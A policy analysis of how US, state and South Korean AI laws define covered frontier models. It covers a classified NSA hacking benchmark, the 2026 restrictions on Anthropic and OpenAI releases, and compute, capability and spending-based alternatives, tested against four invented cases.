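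This approach can cover dangerous models that the state laws miss. Birch or Cedar could be a covered frontier model if it were good enough at hacking, however little compute its training took. But the test considers only hacking, so a model would not be covered just because it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The state laws, by contrast, require developers to assess catastrophic risks that include biological weapons.

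The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service points out, so it is unclear whether a model must be among the most advanced to be covered. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as ones that match or exceed today's most advanced models, but the order makes no such comparison. If the threshold is a fixed level of hacking ability, more models will reach it each year, as with a fixed amount of compute. If officials raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, a model could stop being covered while remaining just as dangerous.

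As with any other benchmark, the result also depends on the harness, the budget and whether the safeguards are on. A test with safeguards on could cover Claude Mythos 5 but not Claude Fable 5, the more restricted version of the same model. Outsiders do not know how the NSA handles this.

The order sets out a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer for the model. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new AI models.

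The White House said on 3 August that the framework for this process was finished but would not be published. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers.

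Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released. A lobbyist it quotes said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. An unnamed source said the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China does not care about.

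That is a large gap for a measure about cyber attacks, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes into working attacks. The Congressional Research Service warns of a similar gap in the United States if major developers decline to take part.

### What happened to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, before the framework was finished, the government restricted access to Anthropic's models by order and to OpenAI's by request.

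| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the government did | imposed export controls on 12 June | asked for a limited launch, which began on 26 June |
| Could the company refuse? | no | legally, yes |
| Effect | access suspended | access only for selected partners |
| Duration | 19 days | about two weeks |

The Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than the new voluntary process. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days, which means access returned around 1 July. She adds that Anthropic's customers had no warning that the government could switch off a product they depended on.

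OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

Neither case shows how the finished framework works or that any of these models met the definition of a covered frontier model. De Mooy describes the process in those weeks as informal, with no published criteria or timelines.

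The Center for American Progress argues that the two cases together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In its view, the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat, and OpenAI complied because it had seen what could happen to a company that did not.

The timing fits that explanation, and Altman's comment shows that OpenAI would have preferred a normal launch. But there is no public evidence of an explicit threat, and a company might accept a two-week delay just to stay on good terms with the government. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wrote both this article and the one from October, so they don't support the argument independently.

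Whatever OpenAI's motives, the government had a say in when the public got GPT-5.6, and it did not have to show that the model met any published definition. A company planning its next release would be unwise to rely only on the order's promise that no licence is required.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The main argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that a public test would help attackers. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), which criticizes the order, explains that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also helps prevent contamination, and it is harder to keep a model's score just below a threshold if nobody outside the government knows where the threshold is.

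Secret tests are also harder to correct, as suggested by the errors in FrontierMath that went uncorrected for a long time. The NSA's test may be better made, but outside researchers cannot find its mistakes. Hickok notes that even a developer's own staff may not learn how their model did if they lack security clearance. The order lets agencies decide whether to share assessments with developers, allowing them to do so "as appropriate".

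De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified, but she objects that a secret test does not require a secret threshold. For decades, the government has published export-control limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She argues that officials could likewise publish which kinds of hacking ability lead to a review, so that a developer can predict the outcome before training ends.

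The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. A company knows a key's length from its own design, but it has to test a model to learn how well the model can hack, and its result may differ from the NSA's. Companies could still judge roughly whether their models qualified from a published description such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help", which would reveal little about the tests.

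Developers also need a way to challenge a decision. De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, with only sensitive details removed, and to let developers appeal to another authority. A company that disputes its status under the state laws can support its case with calculations from its training records. Under the federal order, it would have to argue without having seen the test or knowing the threshold.

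The public has even less information. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Both critics also cite news reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 were among the few detailed government comparisons of leading models that had been published.

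There are strong reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker ones to withhold the general description of what makes a model covered. These reasons do not explain why the framework is unpublished, since it is not classified. Publishing it would at least let developers see how the 30-day period works and what happens when it ends.

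## Would another kind of legal definition work better?

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several alternatives to a fixed compute threshold. Some would let the threshold change, some would test what a model can do, and others would regulate the company instead of the model. Each corrects a weakness of the present laws but loses an advantage of a fixed threshold.

### What a definition has to do

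Ideally, a developer could tell in advance whether a law will cover its model, and could not escape the law by changing something unimportant. The definition would also be closely related to the risk, and easy to apply and update.

These aims conflict, mainly because the facts most closely tied to risk become known last. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results come only after development, and the number of users only after release. A law whose coverage depends on the number of users therefore cannot sensibly regulate how a developer handles its training data. Outsiders also need to be able to check which models a law covers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that if companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may do nothing.

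*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses American export controls to show how a technical definition can become outdated. In the 1990s, the government defined supercomputers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Officials may therefore need the power to replace the measure as well as the threshold.

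The same paper discusses a definition that would cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, which is close to the purpose of frontier rules. Under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency similarly keeps a list of known substances and treats anything not on it as new. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it well enough, but a developer could hardly predict when that would be.

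### The defence of a fixed threshold

Defenders of a fixed threshold point out that developers can calculate their compute in advance and that small companies are exempt. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that a compute threshold could link rules on models to rules on the hardware used to train them. According to Caputo (2025), when larger training runs reliably produced better models, regulators could roughly predict the next advance and prepare for it.

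The exemption for small developers weakens as computing gets cheaper, but not immediately. If 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million in 2024 and the price halves every 2.1 years, it will still cost about $19 million in 2028, which few universities could afford.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that compute will stay easy to count. For example, a company might use a model above the threshold to discover a better model design, then train a new model with that design using much less compute. States could disagree about whether the new model should count as well, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

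This objection matters mostly for models near the threshold. A company that uses 10^24 FLOP is exempt regardless of how failed runs or synthetic data are counted. The better objection is that a model far below the threshold can now be highly capable, and counting compute more precisely would not solve that problem.

### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. In their example, a regulator records that run's compute at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during the period with at least a tenth as much compute is subject to extra reporting requirements.

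The forecasters expected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The table shows how many new models each threshold would cover per year. The figures for fixed thresholds are the differences between consecutive years' median forecasts.

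| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | At least a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

A steady number would help a regulator plan its staffing, but the number is steady largely because of the assumptions. If the largest run's share of all training compute and the split between large and small models both stay within their historical ranges, extra compute makes every model bigger without changing how many are close to the largest. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so about 15 a year is plausible. The 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35.

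The medians in the last column also add up to 60 models over four years, not far below the 81 models above 10^26 FLOP. A moving threshold keeps the total small only if the duties attached to older models end once the threshold rises above them.

Developers face only mild uncertainty from a threshold that depends on what their rivals train. The largest run so far can only be replaced by a larger one, so a model planned to be below today's threshold will still be below next year's.

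The objection that the threshold follows the frontier instead of the danger is harder to answer. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold rose as fast, a model trained this year with compute just above it would be covered, but one trained next year with the same compute would be exempt, even though better methods would probably make it more capable.

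### A capability test that officials keep current

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, wants Congress to direct CAISI to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a process for updating it. Her main objection to a definition based on compute is that models with identical capabilities can face different rules. Besides distillation, she mentions pruning, which removes less useful parameters, and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely. Both produce a smaller model that keeps much of the original's ability.

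Maldonado also wants the category to remain small. As with the government's classified hacking test, that may require officials to raise the standard and exempt models that are still dangerous.

California considered a capability test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which would have extended the law to any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. A developer could have applied this test before training, using its planned compute and its knowledge of current methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the test would have covered models trained with as little as about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, lawmakers replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which excluded cheaper models.

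Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a legal definition based on dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring new duties. Having CAISI run the tests would reduce this problem, but it would need access to models before release and a good harness to bring out their abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect some dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

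American law could make such a definition hard to keep current. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2011, this allowed the Department of Energy to count motors of up to 3 horsepower as "small electric motors" despite the manufacturers' objections. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a later case, *Loper Bright*. Congress can still let an agency define a term, but it should say so explicitly.

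Even a broad authorisation may not let an agency change its definition later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI. A court might reject the change, because judges now expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance.

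Changing a federal rule also takes between several months and several years, and White House review can add several months. If the leading models kept gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would gain 21 points during an 18-month procedure. Congress could set deadlines or shorten the procedure. It could also write a formula into the law, such as the 12-month rule or a tenth of the largest training run, so that the definition could be updated with new data without a new rule.

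### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based only on how much they spend on advanced AI. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. State laws already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but those duties apply only if the company also trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

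Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. They also see no reason to assume that hundreds of such models, run together by one company, would be less dangerous than a single large model.

Some risks come from the company rather than the model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one at a time.

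It may also become difficult to say what counts as a single model. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to research on models that keep learning, so their parameters would change constantly. Under a developer-based law, a company could report regularly on new abilities in any of its models, and separately when it makes a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. With this approach, nobody would have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

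A spending test also avoids many of the problems of counting compute, because failed experiments and synthetic data cost money too. It creates an accounting problem instead, since a company such as Google would have to separate advanced AI research from its other work.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, including models they never release. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so this isn't independent support.

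A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Such measures might miss a small company with an influential model, such as DeepSeek, and include a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on advanced AI largely excludes the huge company, but could still miss the small one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier become very dangerous, and that they have no very good way to regulate those models. But they argue that the leading companies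 would still need special rules, because new risks are likely to appear at those companies first.

### Several tests at once

A law can also combine tests. Each extra test makes the category smaller if a model has to meet all of them, and larger if meeting any one is enough.

The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act apply only if a model meets all of a set of criteria, including at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute and state-of-the-art technology, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The act and the decree that implements it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* says that, under the draft decree, the science minister would set further criteria based on the level of AI technology and the degree of risk.

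This design keeps the main advantage of a fixed threshold, because a company below 10^26 FLOP knows it is exempt. The minister's criteria can exempt outdated models above the threshold, but they cannot cover an efficient model below it.

The Korean category is very small. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the science ministry believed no model in the world had yet reached the compute threshold, though Epoch AI's estimates had put Grok 3 above it since February. South Korea's guidelines have since set out several ways to measure compute, including theoretical estimates and hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* still predicted that the rules would reach only a very limited set of models.

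*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls for South Korea to drop the compute criterion. Instead, the country's AI safety institute would test systems already in use in high-impact sectors and publish its findings. One advantage is that the institute would test a model together with its harness. But the results would come only after people had started relying on the system, and the institute would never test a model that a company kept internal.

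In the United States, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI, would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Regulators can already measure both criteria. Under the plan, the regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and, with CAISI's help, eventually adopt a capability-based definition, which is the hardest part.

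### Four difficult cases

Suppose the largest known training run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so that a threshold at a tenth of it is 5 × 10^25. Four invented models show where the proposals differ:

- **Distilled model:** A start-up that spends $50 million a year on AI research trained it with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It is almost as capable as the leading model it learned from, including at hacking.
- **Internal model:** A company that spends $10 billion a year trained it with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the company's staff use it.
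- **Model in a strong harness:** Its developer spends $300 million a year and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is ordinary, but a small security firm runs hundreds of copies together at great expense, and the combination matches the leaders at hacking.
- **Open-weight model:** Its developer spends $600 million a year and used 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It is five months behind the leaders.

| Definition | Distilled | Internal | In a strong harness | Open-weight |
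|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP | no | yes | no | no |
| A tenth of the largest run | no | yes | no | yes |
| Capability test by CAISI | yes | only if CAISI gets access | only if tested with the harness | depends on the standard |
| Developer spends over $1 billion | no | yes | no | no |
| South Korea's combined test | no | unclear | no | no |
| ARI's combined test | no | yes | no | no |
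| Any one of 10^26 FLOP, capability or spending | yes | yes | only if tested with the harness | depends on the standard |

Whether the spending test covers the distilled model depends on who made it. The test would cover it if the $10 billion company had distilled it from its own larger model, but it doesn't cover small companies that train on the outputs of someone else's model.

The internal model is the easiest to cover, provided the law applies from training onwards. ARI's plan explicitly includes internal use. South Korea's position is less clear. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product there, which suggests a focus on the market.

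The model in a strong harness is the hardest case because the security firm trained nothing, so the change affects neither training compute nor the original developer's spending. A law could regulate how people use AI instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such laws can cover far too much. Under a Texas bill from 2025, they argue, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. Testing models with strong harnesses before release would be less intrusive, but developers would have to do it even for models that look ordinary.

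The moving threshold covers the open-weight model only because of the numbers chosen here. If another company completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and an identical model trained afterwards would be exempt. The law also has to apply to open-weight models before release, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

A definition that a model can meet by passing any one of several tests covers the most cases, but the start-up cannot be sure before training whether its small model will pass the capability test. It might have to pay for testing just to find out that it is exempt.

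A law can use different definitions for different duties. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. A duty to protect secret algorithms concerns a company's conduct, so it could depend on research spending. Restrictions on who may use a model's hacking abilities should depend on a test of those abilities. A duty to notify the government before training has to depend on planned compute or spending.
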